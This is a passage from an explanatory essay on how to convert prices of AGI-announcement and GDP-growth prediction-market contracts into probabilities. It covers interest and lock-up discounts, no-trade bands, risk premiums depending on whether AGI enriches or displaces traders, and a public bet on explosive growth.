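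The correction also improves calibration more than accuracy. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it reduced the mean squared gap between prices and observed frequencies by 20%, compared with about 1% for contracts within 30 days of settlement. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between each price and the outcome of 0 or 1, improved by only 0.6% for the same long-dated contracts. Most of that score comes from uncertainty about the outcome, which adjusting for interest cannot reduce.

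A discount can remain even after the outcome is known. One contract asked whether Russia would capture the railway station in Kostyantynivka, a Ukrainian city, by 31 August 2025. When the deadline passed, the answer was clearly no, but Polymarket's oracle did not settle the contract until the next morning. Holders of NO who wanted cash immediately could sell at 99.9 cents to people willing to wait a few hours. The most successful trader making such purchases earned about $23,600 from 35,000 trades, with a median profit of 4 cents per trade. The smallest possible price change is a tenth of a cent, so these trades are better evidence that a discount exists than of its size.

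The implied returns also changed over time. They were high early in Polymarket's history and fell from late 2024, as more people began trading. Before the November 2024 US election, they loosely tracked lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service. A value of D estimated in one year may therefore be wrong for the next.

The discount for locked-up money is smaller when traders can combine bets on linked outcomes to get most of their money back early. If a Polymarket event has three possible winners, A, B and C, a NO share on A plus a NO share on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C, and Polymarket lets traders make this exchange in some events. With eight outcomes, if a dollar paid at resolution is worth 96 cents today, a nearly certain NO share should cost about 99.4 cents instead of 96. Traders can't do this with contracts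 on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, 2028 or 2030, because one announcement can make all three pay.

Kalshi pays interest on open positions. Its near-certain contracts stayed closer to $1 than Polymarket's, and their prices depended less on the time left until resolution. Gebele and Matthes draw this comparison from a chart. The two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules, so interest may explain only part of the difference in prices.

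### Why dividing by D fails for a cheap YES share

Dividing by D does not correct every long-dated price. For the Jesus contract, D was about 0.96. Dividing the NO price by 0.96 gives a sensible 100%, but dividing the YES price of 4 cents raises the implied probability of the Second Coming from 4% to 4.2%. The two probabilities then add up to more than 100%.

The equation can't hold for both shares at once. Suppose everybody agrees that an event four years away has a 5% chance, and everybody wants a 5% annual return, so D is 0.82. A YES share is then worth 0.05 × 0.82, or about 4 cents, and a NO share is worth 0.95 × 0.82, or about 78 cents. Together they are worth 82 cents to hold, but traders can immediately merge one share of each into $1. The two prices therefore have to add up to $1, so at least one share must cost more than it is worth to hold.

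To find which prices are possible, let p be the shared belief. Traders want to buy YES if π is below pD. They want to buy NO if 1 − π is below (1 − p)D, which is the same as π being above 1 − (1 − p)D. Between those limits nobody has a reason to trade, so the price can be anywhere in the band

pD ≤ π ≤ 1 − (1 − p)D.

In the example, the band runs from 4.1 cents to 21.8 cents. Its width is 1 − D for any p, so it is about 18 cents wide whether the chance is 5% or 50%. The distortion is much more serious at 5%, because the top of the band is more than four times the true probability.

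Prices of unlikely events also tend to settle near the top of the range in which most traders have no reason to bet. Suppose a few enthusiasts put the chance at 40% and everybody else puts it at 5%. The enthusiasts will pay up to 33 cents for YES, but the others won't buy NO until YES costs about 22 cents. If the majority has enough money, the price settles there, and you can learn almost nothing from it about how strongly the enthusiasts believe. Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen has no reason to pay more than 82 cents for NO, so no new bet will push YES below 18 cents, even if everybody thinks the chance is 5%.

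A lower price is therefore evidence of how patient the traders are. If a four-year YES share trades at 10 cents and earns no interest, the buyers of NO have paid 90 cents to get back at most $1, a return of no more than 2.7% a year. Either they have few better uses for the money or they expect to sell early.

Selling early helps only if the next buyer accepts a lower return. Otherwise that buyer also wants to be paid for the remaining time. At the top of the band, with the chance of the event fixed at 5%, YES would fall from 22 cents to 18 after one year, 14 after two and 10 after three. Someone watching the chart might think traders had come to see the event as less likely, even though their estimates hadn't changed.

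The same arithmetic can make prices across a series of deadlines imply too high a chance each year. Suppose everybody knows an event is impossible, but YES trades at the top of its band. With a required return of 5% a year, the price is 4.8 cents for a one-year deadline, 9.3 for two years, 13.6 for three and 17.7 for four. A reader who subtracts neighbouring prices and allows for earlier announcements, as in the previous section, will calculate a 4.8% chance each year. Kalshi's OpenAI series in April 2026 implied a steady 13% a year. If those prices were at the top of their bands, and traders required a 5% annual return and earned no interest, the true figure would be about 9%.

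### From a price back to beliefs

A reader who sees a price needs to run the calculation the other way. Solving both limits for p gives

1 − (1 − π)/D ≤ p ≤ π/D,

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. This is the no-trade region that Page and Clemen derived, in different notation. Dividing the price by D gives only the upper limit, so for a cheap YES share it picks the end of the range that is less likely to be right.

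If the position earns interest at rate i, the trader gives up only the difference between the required return r and i. Over t years, D becomes ((1 + i)/(1 + r))ᵗ. In the four-year example, 4% interest raises D from 0.82 to 0.96, and the band for a 5% chance narrows to about 5–9 cents.

The table applies these formulas to Kalshi's OpenAI series, with a required return of 5%. The last column uses the 3.5% interest that Kalshi paid in December 2026.

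| Announcement by OpenAI | Price, April 2026 | Beliefs that fit, no interest | Beliefs that fit, 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 cents | 12–16% | 14–15% |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents | 20–28% | 24–27% |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents | 33–53% | 41–46% |

These are beliefs about an announcement and still need converting into beliefs about AGI. The upper limits are also somewhat too high, because holders of YES can collect as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement, whereas holders of NO have to wait for the deadline. If announcements were equally likely at any time before 2030, the average wait for a winning YES share would be half as long. The 53% upper limit would then fall to about 48%, and the lower limit would stay at 33%.

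The correction is small for a contract that ends soon. Polymarket's YES share on OpenAI cost 12 cents in early June 2026, with about seven months left. If traders want a return of 5% a year and earn no interest on the money they lock up, that price fits any belief from 9% to 12%. Lock-up alone would explain less than 3 of the 12 cents, so traders who wanted an ordinary return must have seen some real chance of an announcement, or of a ruling in favour of YES.

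### What the exchanges pay for waiting

Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, and values the positions at the last traded price. To qualify, users must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250, including their positions. The column without interest may be the right one for a small bettor whose only position is an AGI contract. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced interest on positions, and it can change at any time, so a trader who buys NO on a contract that ends in four years can't lock in today's rate.

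Polymarket pays its 4% reward only on selected events. The March 2026 list had thirteen events, all political, such as the 2028 US presidential election and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. Holders of the OpenAI contract did not receive the reward.

The reward also applies to both sides of a position, so a trader can hold YES and NO together on an eligible event and collect about 4% without taking any risk on the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this may worsen the distortion in contracts without rewards, because a trader who can earn 4% this way has less reason to accept a lower return on them. They didn't see this effect clearly in their data, nor did they see any obvious change in implied returns that the programme might have caused.

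Paying interest at a bank's rate may not be enough to solve the problem. Intrade already paid interest on balances above $20,000, and its long-term prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that people who enjoy betting don't want to wait a year between bets, and that skilled traders have better uses for their money. Someone who makes 2% on each of five trades in a row earns more than 10%, but can't make those trades while the money is tied up. If a trader wants 10% a year and receives 3.5% in interest, a contract on an event with a 5% chance, resolving in four years, is still not worth trading at any price between about 4 and 26 cents.

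Borrowing would address the lock-up more directly, because a trader could hold the same position with less of their own money. In September 2026 Kalshi asked the CFTC to let it offer margin trading, in which customers borrow part of the cost of a position. According to The New Republic's *Kalshi Begs Trump Administration for Even More Power*, Kalshi intends it for contracts that expire far in the future and would charge more for the leverage as expiry approached. CoinGape's *Kalshi Seeks CFTC Approval to Offer Margin Trading on Event Contracts* adds that eligible contracts would include "economic, financial, political, commercial, and other objectively verifiable events", and that only traders who meet capital requirements could use margin. The Block's *Polymarket files applications to offer regulated margin trading in US* reported that a Polymarket affiliate applied in July for one of the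 registrations it would need to offer margin trading in the United States.

If an AGI contract qualified, a fund that thought YES was too expensive could borrow part of the price of NO shares instead of tying up the full amount for years. But the loan would bring the market price closer to the probability only if the exchange charged less for it than the fund could earn elsewhere.

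## Is a dollar worth more or less if AGI arrives, and how does that move the price?

A winning YES share on AGI pays a dollar only in a world where AGI has arrived. Even if traders lost nothing by waiting for the payout and all agreed on the odds, the price would still depend on how much a dollar is worth in that world. For the homeowner insuring against fire, a dollar was worth four times as much after a fire. Nobody knows the multiple for AGI, or even whether a dollar would be worth more or less.

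### The correction formula

Take the trader who sets the price, and let p be the chance this trader gives the event. Measure money so that an extra dollar is worth 1 to the trader, on average, if the event does not happen, and R if it does. Someone who buys a YES share at price π gains 1 − π dollars with probability p and loses π dollars with probability 1 − p. Buying is attractive when pR(1 − π) is greater than (1 − p)π, and selling is attractive when it is smaller. The trader has no reason to do either when the two are equal:

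pR(1 − π) = (1 − p)π.

Solving for the price gives

π = pR / (pR + 1 − p),

and solving for the probability gives

p = π / (π + R(1 − π)).

The price of YES equals its probability if R is 1, is higher if R is above 1 because YES then works as insurance, and is lower if R is below 1. Economists call the gap a risk premium. In He and Treich's log-utility market, a 15% belief in an event that would double everybody's wealth led to a price of 8.1 cents, and this formula gives the same answer when R is one half. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the general rule for any number of outcomes, which is that each outcome's price is proportional to its probability times the value of a dollar if it happens.

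The correction looks simpler in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The trader's condition rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = R × p / (1 − p),

and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds of the price = log-odds of the probability + log R.

So a given R shifts every price by the same amount in log-odds, but not in percentage points. If R is 2, a price of 15 cents implies a probability of 8%, 50 cents implies 33%, and 95 cents implies 90%. The shift also cancels out when comparing prices over time. If YES rises from 10 cents to 20, the odds implied by the price multiply by 2.25, and so do the odds of the event, whatever R is, as long as it hasn't changed.

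### One price in three worlds

To put a number on R, economists usually assume constant relative risk aversion. An extra dollar is then worth c^(−γ) to someone whose consumption, or yearly spending on goods and services, is c. This is the same γ that measured caution in the earlier examples. It gives

R = (consumption with AGI / consumption without AGI)^(−γ).

Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1 (log utility), and divides that value by 16 if γ is 4.

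Suppose YES costs 15 cents and γ is 4. If the trader expects AGI to raise their consumption by 50%, R is 1.5^(−4), or about 0.20, and the formula gives a probability of about 47%. The trader pays only 15 cents because the payout would arrive when they are consuming more and an extra dollar is worth less to them.

Now suppose that AGI takes over the trader's work and cuts their consumption by 25%, the figure used in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026). R is then 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, and the same 15 cents implies a probability of only about 5%. The trader is willing to pay more than the contract's expected payout because it insures them against this loss.

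If AGI kills everyone, a winning share is worth nothing to its owner. If ξ is the chance that AGI kills everyone given that it arrives, R is (1 − ξ) times what it would be if people were sure to survive. With ξ at 20%, the probability implied by the price rises from 47% to 53% for the enriched trader and from 5% to 7% for the displaced trader. The risk of extinction always lowers the price of YES, so the people most afraid of AGI may be unwilling to pay much for a bet that it is coming.

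Chen accepts that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero. Putting zero into the formula for R would be a mistake, because it would make a dollar look infinitely valuable.

The table shows the probability implied by 15 cents for other values of γ, without extinction:

| Trader's consumption if AGI arrives | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 26% | 41% | 74% |
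| Rises 50% | 21% | 28% | 47% |
| Falls 25% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| Halves | 8% | 4% | 1% |

With a tenfold rise and γ at 4, R is one ten-thousandth, and the formula turns a 15-cent price into a probability of 99.9%. It is much more likely that the people who set the price don't expect to become ten times as rich, or don't think about the value of money this way at all, than that they are certain of AGI.

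The choice of γ matters nearly as much as the choice of world, and for AGI there is no good way to check it. For the stock market, γ can be fitted to past outcomes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) converts risk-neutral probabilities for the S&P 500 index into physical ones by assuming that the value of a dollar depends on the level of the index, and it chooses the γ that makes the resulting one-month forecasts correct on average. This method requires many months of forecasts and outcomes, and AGI can arrive only once. Bond and stock prices may give an indirect estimate of R, but that estimate would need its own assumptions.

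### Mixing the worlds

A real trader doesn't know which of these worlds AGI would bring. R is then the average value of a dollar across them, weighted by how likely the trader thinks each one is if AGI arrives. Suppose the trader gives a 60% chance to the 50% gain, 30% to the 25% loss and 10% to extinction. With γ at 4,

R = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 3.16 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 1.07,

and 15 cents implies about 14%. The trader is twice as likely to gain as to lose, and the average survivor is richer, yet the price is slightly too high. Bad outcomes count for more because a dollar is worth 16 times as much to the displaced trader as to the enriched one.

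Without extinction, R reaches 1 when the chance of displacement is about 27%. If the trader's fear of displacement is lower than that, the price understates the probability of AGI, and if it is higher, the price overstates it. Here is what 15 cents implies for several mixtures, still with γ at 4:

| Chance of displacement if people survive | No extinction risk | 20% extinction risk | 50% extinction risk |
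|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 42% |
| 25% | 16% | 19% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 100% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

An outsider can't tell from the price which cell applies. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) makes the general point that a trader's behaviour reveals only the product of belief and marginal utility, which many combinations of beliefs and utilities could produce. For example, someone who thinks AGI is likely and expects it to make them rich can be content with a price of 15 cents, and so can someone who thinks it is unlikely but worries about losing their job to it.

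### Why AI stocks might work as insurance

Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses the displacement case to explain the high prices of AI stocks. Chen calls a sudden jump in AI productivity a singularity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 75% (1.5 × 0.5) of what it otherwise would have. The rest of total consumption goes to people who own private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange.

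Ordinary investors would like to own that capital because it gains value when their own consumption falls. They can't buy it, and some of it will belong to companies that don't exist yet. So they buy the closest substitute, shares in listed AI companies. In the model, these companies pay 15% of all dividends before a singularity and 32% after it. Investors accept a high price for shares that protect them against a loss, just as homeowners do for fire insurance.

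In the paper's model, with a 1% chance of a singularity each year and no risk of extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other stocks cost 13.3 times theirs. If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The paper compares this gap with the faster rise of the AI-heavy NASDAQ index since 2015. It acknowledges that the rise partly reflects growth in earnings, so the comparison is weak evidence that investors are buying AI stocks as insurance.

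A YES share would be a purer form of this insurance. An AI stock also pays dividends in years without a singularity, so the hedge accounts for only part of its price, whereas a YES share pays only if a singularity happens, when a dollar is worth 3.2 times as much. With the same numbers, a one-year YES share would cost about 3.1 cents if the chance of a singularity were 1%.

The fixed payout of a YES share also affects its price. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which households have log utility and AI may cause a loss that everybody shares. If the loss cuts all output by a quarter, dividends also fall by a quarter, while the value of each remaining dollar rises by a third. The two effects cancel exactly, so the risk of the loss doesn't change what owners will pay for those dividends. A YES share on the same loss would still pay a full dollar,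 and because that dollar would be worth more, the share would cost more than the probability of the loss.

AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper. Chen gave them a specification of about a page and a half and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts, let the agents revise it and corrected a handful of errors by hand. Chen reports in the preface that one proposition is wrong as stated. It concerns households that would block AI development even when the winners could compensate the losers, and it holds only if there is no extinction risk. The stock prices don't depend on that proposition, and anyone can check the R of 3.2 with a calculator. But the model assumes the 25% fall in consumption and the γ of 4, so it isn't evidence that AGI would make the typical investor poorer.

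Policy could also move the price of an AGI contract. Suppose the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% after a singularity and gave the money to households, losing 15% of it to waste. On the paper's figures, where the household starts with 70% of total consumption, its consumption would rise by about 11% instead of falling by 25%, and R would drop from 3.2 to 0.67. A YES share that cost 15 cents before traders expected the tax would then cost about 3.6 cents. A newspaper might report that traders now thought AGI was less likely, even though every trader still gave it the same 5% chance.

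### Who gains from AGI?

The correction depends on whether the traders who set the price would gain or lose, which economic theory can't tell us. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which machines can do essentially all work. In all of them, growth rises dramatically and a smaller share of income goes to workers. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a smaller share of a much larger total.

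How much a dollar is worth to someone if AGI arrives depends heavily on what they own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models both faster growth and the replacement of human labour, with households that live on wages and returns from capital. As a simple illustration, suppose AGI doubles income from capital and halves wages. A household that gets half its income from capital is then 25% better off, while one that gets a fifth from capital is 20% worse off. With γ at 4 and households spending all their income, a price of 15 cents implies a probability of 30% if the first household sets it and 7% if the second does.

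The two households could also agree on the probability of AGI and still want to trade. Suppose an AI engineer expects a 50% gain from AGI and a translator expects a 25% loss, both have γ at 4, and both put the chance of AGI at 15%. The engineer would sell YES at any price above 3.4 cents and the translator would buy it at any price below 36 cents, so any price in between would suit them both.

If the engineer and the translator could bet on a large enough scale, the engineer would pay the translator if AGI arrived, and a dollar would become closer in value to the two of them. Today's contracts are too small for that, so the price depends on who happens to be trading. People who bet on AI may own more technology stocks than most people, which would put R below 1, but what else they own can't be seen from their exchange accounts.

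In many other markets, competition would remove the risk premium. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* explains this with a coin toss. A cautious trader might offer to buy heads at 48 cents and sell it at 52. Someone richer, who minds the risk less, can offer 49 and 51, and someone richer still can offer 49.5 and 50.5, until the price is very close to 50. But this requires rich traders who are indifferent to the event, and there might be few who are indifferent to AGI. Richer traders would then have their own R, and competition would move the price to reflect that R instead of removing the premium.

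According to *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), three of the largest trading firms, Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, did not trade on Kalshi during the period the paper covers, partly because they had no way to hedge the positions they would have to hold.

### Can such small bets carry a risk premium?

Trading on Polymarket's AGI contract amounts to only about $155 per person, so it seems odd to apply risk aversion, and there is a well-known argument against doing so. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if people dislike small risks only because each extra dollar is worth less to them, they must dislike larger risks to an absurd degree. Someone who always refuses a coin toss that loses $100 or wins $110 would also have to refuse one that loses $1,000 or wins any amount. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) repeats the exercise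 for people who supply their own probabilities and finds that refusing a bet implies only that they would refuse more extreme and less attractive bets.

Rabin's argument is right about the risk from the bet itself. Suppose a trader who consumes $50,000 a year buys 100 YES shares at 15 cents. The bet either adds $85 to their consumption or takes $15 away. With γ at 4, this changes the value of a dollar if YES wins, relative to its value if NO wins, by less than 1%, and changes the implied probability by about a tenth of a percentage point.

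AGI, however, would change this trader's consumption with or without the bet. If it cost them $12,500 a year, a dollar from the YES share would be worth 3.2 times as much to them as a dollar in the world without AGI, even if they bet only 15 cents. A smaller stake reduces the importance of the payout and the cost of the bet by the same proportion, so the break-even price doesn't change.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examined several ways of paying an expert to reveal a probability. As the payments shrink towards zero, the answer approaches the expert's true belief, but only if the expert has no other stake in the event. If the expert does have one, the answer can differ from the belief however the payments work. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, likewise found that small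 gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the value of money.

A better reason to doubt the correction is that traders may not consider what a dollar would be worth to them after AGI. R affects the price only if they do, and a $155 bet is too small to protect a career. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone holds the same belief and trades only for excitement, while trying to lose as little money as possible. The price in that market equals the shared belief. Its traders ignore what a dollar is worth in each outcome, which amounts to setting R at 1.

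That may be closer to the truth for today's AGI contracts than any of the three worlds. But people who bet for fun also distort prices. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that, in markets about a particular company or person, YES contracts were overpriced at every price level relative to how often they paid out. The traders whose standing offers these buyers accepted earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract. A contract on an OpenAI announcement falls into this category. If it is overpriced, excitement may explain that as well as fear of displacement does, and we can't tell which is responsible from the price alone.

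*Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?* (Yang, 2026) uses 290,730 settled contracts to estimate a constant shift similar to log R, but on a scale based on the normal distribution instead of log-odds. On average, a contract on an event with a 10% chance cost about 13.5 cents, which is what an R of 1.4 would produce. The shift was larger for long-running contracts and close to zero for those with more than $10,000 in trading volume.

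Polymarket's AGI contract had passed that volume by June 2026, but its price may still need correction. The past average covers events such as basketball games and central bank decisions, which change few people's living standards. It is therefore a much better measure of traders' habits than of R, and it provides little evidence of what traders would pay for a dollar after AGI.

The argument from gambling would weaken if trading in the contracts grew. A pension fund that used them to protect its members against displacement would have to consider what the payout would be worth to those members, and its trades could be large enough to set the price. Some traders may already discount the payout because they think "money won't matter after AGI." Anyone who avoids YES for that reason is in effect using an R below 1.

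### Would a richer world make dollars less valuable?

The argument so far has been that higher consumption makes an extra dollar less valuable. That assumes people would spend the extra money on much the same kinds of things. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* describes a society whose only product is horses. Past a certain point, another horse adds very little to anyone's life. If someone then invents the smartphone, extra money becomes useful again.

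In Trammell's model, people spread their consumption evenly across the available products, so the value of an extra dollar depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the range of products both double, an extra dollar is worth the same as before. This holds only if the new products offer something that no quantity of the older ones could, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size wouldn't count as a new product.

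In the formula for R, consumption per product replaces consumption. If AGI raised consumption by 50% and the range of products by 25%, consumption per product would rise by 20%. With γ at 4, R would be 0.48 instead of 0.20, and a price of 15 cents would imply a probability of 27% instead of 47%. If the range of products also rose by 50%, R would be 1 and the price would need no correction.

The model might also explain why estimates of γ disagree. According to Trammell, people act as if γ were high when they give up returns to avoid risk, but as if it were low when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer. They may save because they expect that future to offer better things to buy. AGI resembles a sudden windfall in some ways and decades of invention in others, so it isn't clear that an estimate from either kind of choice applies.

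History gives some support for a middle position. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that as people grew richer, new goods considerably slowed the fall in marginal utility but did not reverse it. The commenter therefore expects most investors who think AI will greatly increase their own consumption to value extra dollars less. Another commenter thinks a dollar could become more valuable if it bought a longer life. That would depend on the treatment's price, because people would value each extra dollar highly if another decade of life cost more than most of them had, but would have little need for more money if it were cheap.

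AGI could also make life much better without changing the value of an extra dollar. If it cured diseases for free, everyone might be much happier but still do the same things with another dollar, and R would be 1. Asking traders whether they expect AGI to go well is therefore a poor way to estimate R. It would be better to ask how much they would give up in a world without AGI to have another $100 in a world with it.

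### Getting paid, and for what

A trader might survive AGI and still not collect on a winning YES share, because the exchange could fail, a government could freeze its accounts, or the currency could lose its value. If a surviving owner has a chance u of collecting nothing, R is multiplied by a further 1 − u. With ξ at 10%, u at 20% and no other change in the value of money, R is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and a price of 15 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Fear of dying and fear of not collecting lower the price in the same way, so a low price isn't evidence for one over the other.

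The deadline also affects R. A NO contract on AGI before 2027 still pays out if AGI arrives in 2028. A trader who expects AGI in 2028 if it doesn't arrive before 2027, and who can save or borrow in the meantime, will be about as rich whether YES or NO wins, which brings R closer to 1. R is probably further from 1 for a contract with a distant deadline, because NO then wins mainly if AGI arrives very late or never.

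The main contracts also pay on an announcement, and an unfounded announcement hardly changes what a dollar is worth. R should therefore apply only to the probability of AGI itself, after the price has been corrected for how announcements are made. With the earlier figures, a 60% chance that a company would announce real AGI and a 5% chance of an unfounded claim, a price of 15 cents converts to an 18% chance of AGI. Applying R to that 18% gives 53% for the enriched trader and 7% for the displaced one. Applying R first would give 77% and 0.5%, because it would treat every false claim as if it had transformed the economy.

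## What do contracts and bets on GDP growth imply about explosive growth?

A contract on GDP growth pays according to a published number, so nobody has to interpret a company's announcement to settle it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces, and real GDP leaves out the effect of rising prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a US government agency, publishes the US figure every quarter. ClearMarket's *Will GDP growth in 2026 exceed 2%?* gives Kalshi's contract on 2026 growth an A for the clarity of its rules, while Polymarket's OpenAI contract got a C.

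In the notation used for announcements, f is close to zero, because an executive's claim cannot produce 15% growth. The uncertainty is instead in h, the chance that a real transformation of the economy shows up in the official figure before the deadline.

Growth contracts are also more closely tied to the value of a dollar than AGI contracts are. AGI might make the typical trader richer or poorer, but explosive growth in output per person makes the average person richer almost by definition. The marginal-value ratio R should then be below 1 for the average trader, and the price of YES should be below its probability. But someone who loses a job in the boom can still have an R above 1, and output can rise faster than consumption if most of the increase goes into new data centres.

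In its filing with the CFTC, Kalshi described an early GDP contract as a way for businesses to hedge against changes in growth. A firm that does badly in recessions would buy the contracts that pay when growth is low. If many firms did this, prices would overstate the probability of low growth and understate the probability of high growth.

### From strikes to a distribution

Most of Kalshi's economic contracts pay out if a number exceeds a threshold, called a strike. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) turn the prices at different strikes into a probability distribution by subtracting neighbouring prices, as with a ladder of dates. For example, a contract on the Federal Reserve's interest rate being above 4% in December 2025 cost 40 cents and one on it being above 4.25% cost 22 cents, so the implied probability of a rate above 4% but no higher than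 4.25% was 18%.

The method works least well for extreme outcomes, and explosive growth is among the most extreme. Few people trade the outermost strikes, so the last prices there may be stale and out of order. Diercks and colleagues deal with this by starting at the most likely outcome and working outwards, so that a stale price at the edge can't distort the middle. They also tried using the midpoint between bid and ask instead of the last trade price, but their interest-rate forecasts got worse, probably because the gap between bid and ask is sometimes very wide for unlikely outcomes.

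Kalshi's markets have forecast ordinary growth well. Over the first half of 2025, the average growth forecast implied by Kalshi's prices fell by nearly a percentage point, as did the forecast in the New York Fed's survey of market participants. On 3 July the prices implied about a 40% chance of growth below 1% and a median close to the 1.4% that professional forecasters expected. By December the market's forecast had risen to 2.3%, according to *2026 recession odds all time low*, an article by Gallagher on Kalshi's news site. The official figure in February 2026 was 2.2%.

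Kalshi's traders differed more from the professionals on bad outcomes. They gave much more weight to the economy shrinking in 2025 than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did, although the gap had mostly closed by the middle of the year. Diercks and colleagues suggest that a risk premium or a difference between amateur traders and professional forecasters could explain the gap. A dollar is worth more in a recession, so a risk premium would raise the price of a contract that pays out in one, which matches what they observed.

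They looked for risk premiums more directly with a uniformity test. For each past release, they used the prices to calculate the probability of a value at or below the one that occurred. If the distributions are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that, for example, a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution. They ran the test on prices from the day of the release and from 28 days earlier.

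The distributions for the Federal Reserve's interest rate and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, passed the test, with p-values between 20% and 62%. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this uneven if the distributions are right. Unemployment and headline inflation were borderline, with p-values between 3% and 6%. Low values of both came up slightly more often than the distributions predicted, so traders had paid a little too much for contracts on high inflation and high unemployment, as people who want protection against hard times would.

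If the same habit affects growth contracts, those that pay in a recession cost too much and those that pay in a boom cost too little. But the test did not cover GDP, and there is little data for extending it. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) counted only 30 Kalshi events on GDP or recessions, of which 13 gave usable distributions at fixed times before the result. A test that looks no more than 28 days ahead also can't detect a premium for a boom several years away.

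### Kalshi's contract on 2030

Kalshi's *GDPYEAR*, the rulebook for its yearly growth contracts, bases settlement on BEA's advance estimate, the first one published, and excludes later revisions. For 2030, that estimate should come out in early 2031. The broker Robinhood also offers the contract. Its *US real GDP growth in 2030* describes half-point bins, such as "5.6% to 6.0%", between "0.0% or below" and "6.1% or above", for a total of 14 bins.

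The top bin pays the same whether the economy grows by 6.1% or 60%, so its price can only put a ceiling on the chance of explosive growth. It cost no more than 8 cents, because the three most expensive bins were 2.6–3.0% (13 cents), zero or below (8 cents) and 1.6–2.0% (8 cents). If traders want a 5% return and earn Kalshi's 3.5% interest while they wait, a price of 8 cents is consistent with them putting the chance of growth in the top bin anywhere from about 2% to 8.5%.

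Even that ceiling may mean very little. If the 14 prices add up to about a dollar, the eleven cheaper bins average 6.5 cents each, close to the 7.1 cents that someone who knew nothing about the economy would put in each bin by splitting a dollar evenly. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects growth of 1.8% a year in 2029 and 2030 (*By the Numbers*, 2026), but the bin containing that figure was cheaper than the one a percentage point higher. Traders may expect AI to add a point to growth, or hardly anyone may have traded.

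The second explanation is more likely. ClearMarket counted only $17,183 in trading across all 14 bins of the 2026 contract. The 2030 contract has probably drawn less, since it settles years later. Kalshi also sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per strike for each member, above which it can ask a trader to explain the position. For comparison, Diercks and colleagues report that Kalshi's maximum exposure in a single market reaches $7 million.

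A wide top bin also affects any average calculated from the prices, because the calculation has to assume a typical growth rate for that open-ended bin. Angelini's cautious assumption, based on the width of the neighbouring bin, would be about 6.3% for the 2030 contract. If the top bin has a 5% chance but growth there would be 20%, the calculated average is 0.7 percentage points too low. A headline forecast of 2.3% or 2.5% can therefore leave out nearly all of the explosive growth that traders think possible.

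Kalshi could list a contract on 15% growth without changing its rules, which allow thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. But the smallest price is 1 cent, so readers couldn't use the price to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance.

The yearly measure is also slow to reflect a boom, because Kalshi compares average GDP over a whole year with the average over the year before. If an economy growing at 2% a year switched to a 15% rate on 1 January, its GDP in the fourth quarter would be 15% larger than a year earlier, but its yearly growth under Kalshi's rules would be only 10%. In a normal year the two measures are close. For 2025, CBO puts growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter at 1.9%, and BEA's revised yearly figure is 2.1%.

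### The August 2026 bet

The clearest public odds on explosive growth come from a private bet. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X in August 2026, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records what they and three others agreed. MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The total of $300,000 is about 17 times the amount ClearMarket reports as traded on Kalshi's 2026 growth contract.

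The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. The document gives the implied probability as 20%, because $60,000 is a fifth of the total.

That would be right if a dollar were worth the same with and without the boom. Otherwise, the earlier correction for R applies with a price of 20 cents, and the fast-growth side should take the bet only if its estimate is above

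p = 1 / (1 + 4R).

The other side should accept if its own estimate is below the threshold given by its own R. The table shows the threshold for a bettor whose consumption would be 1.13, 1.5 or 2 times as high with the boom as without it:

| Consumption with the boom, relative to without | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 22% | 24% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 36% | 56% |
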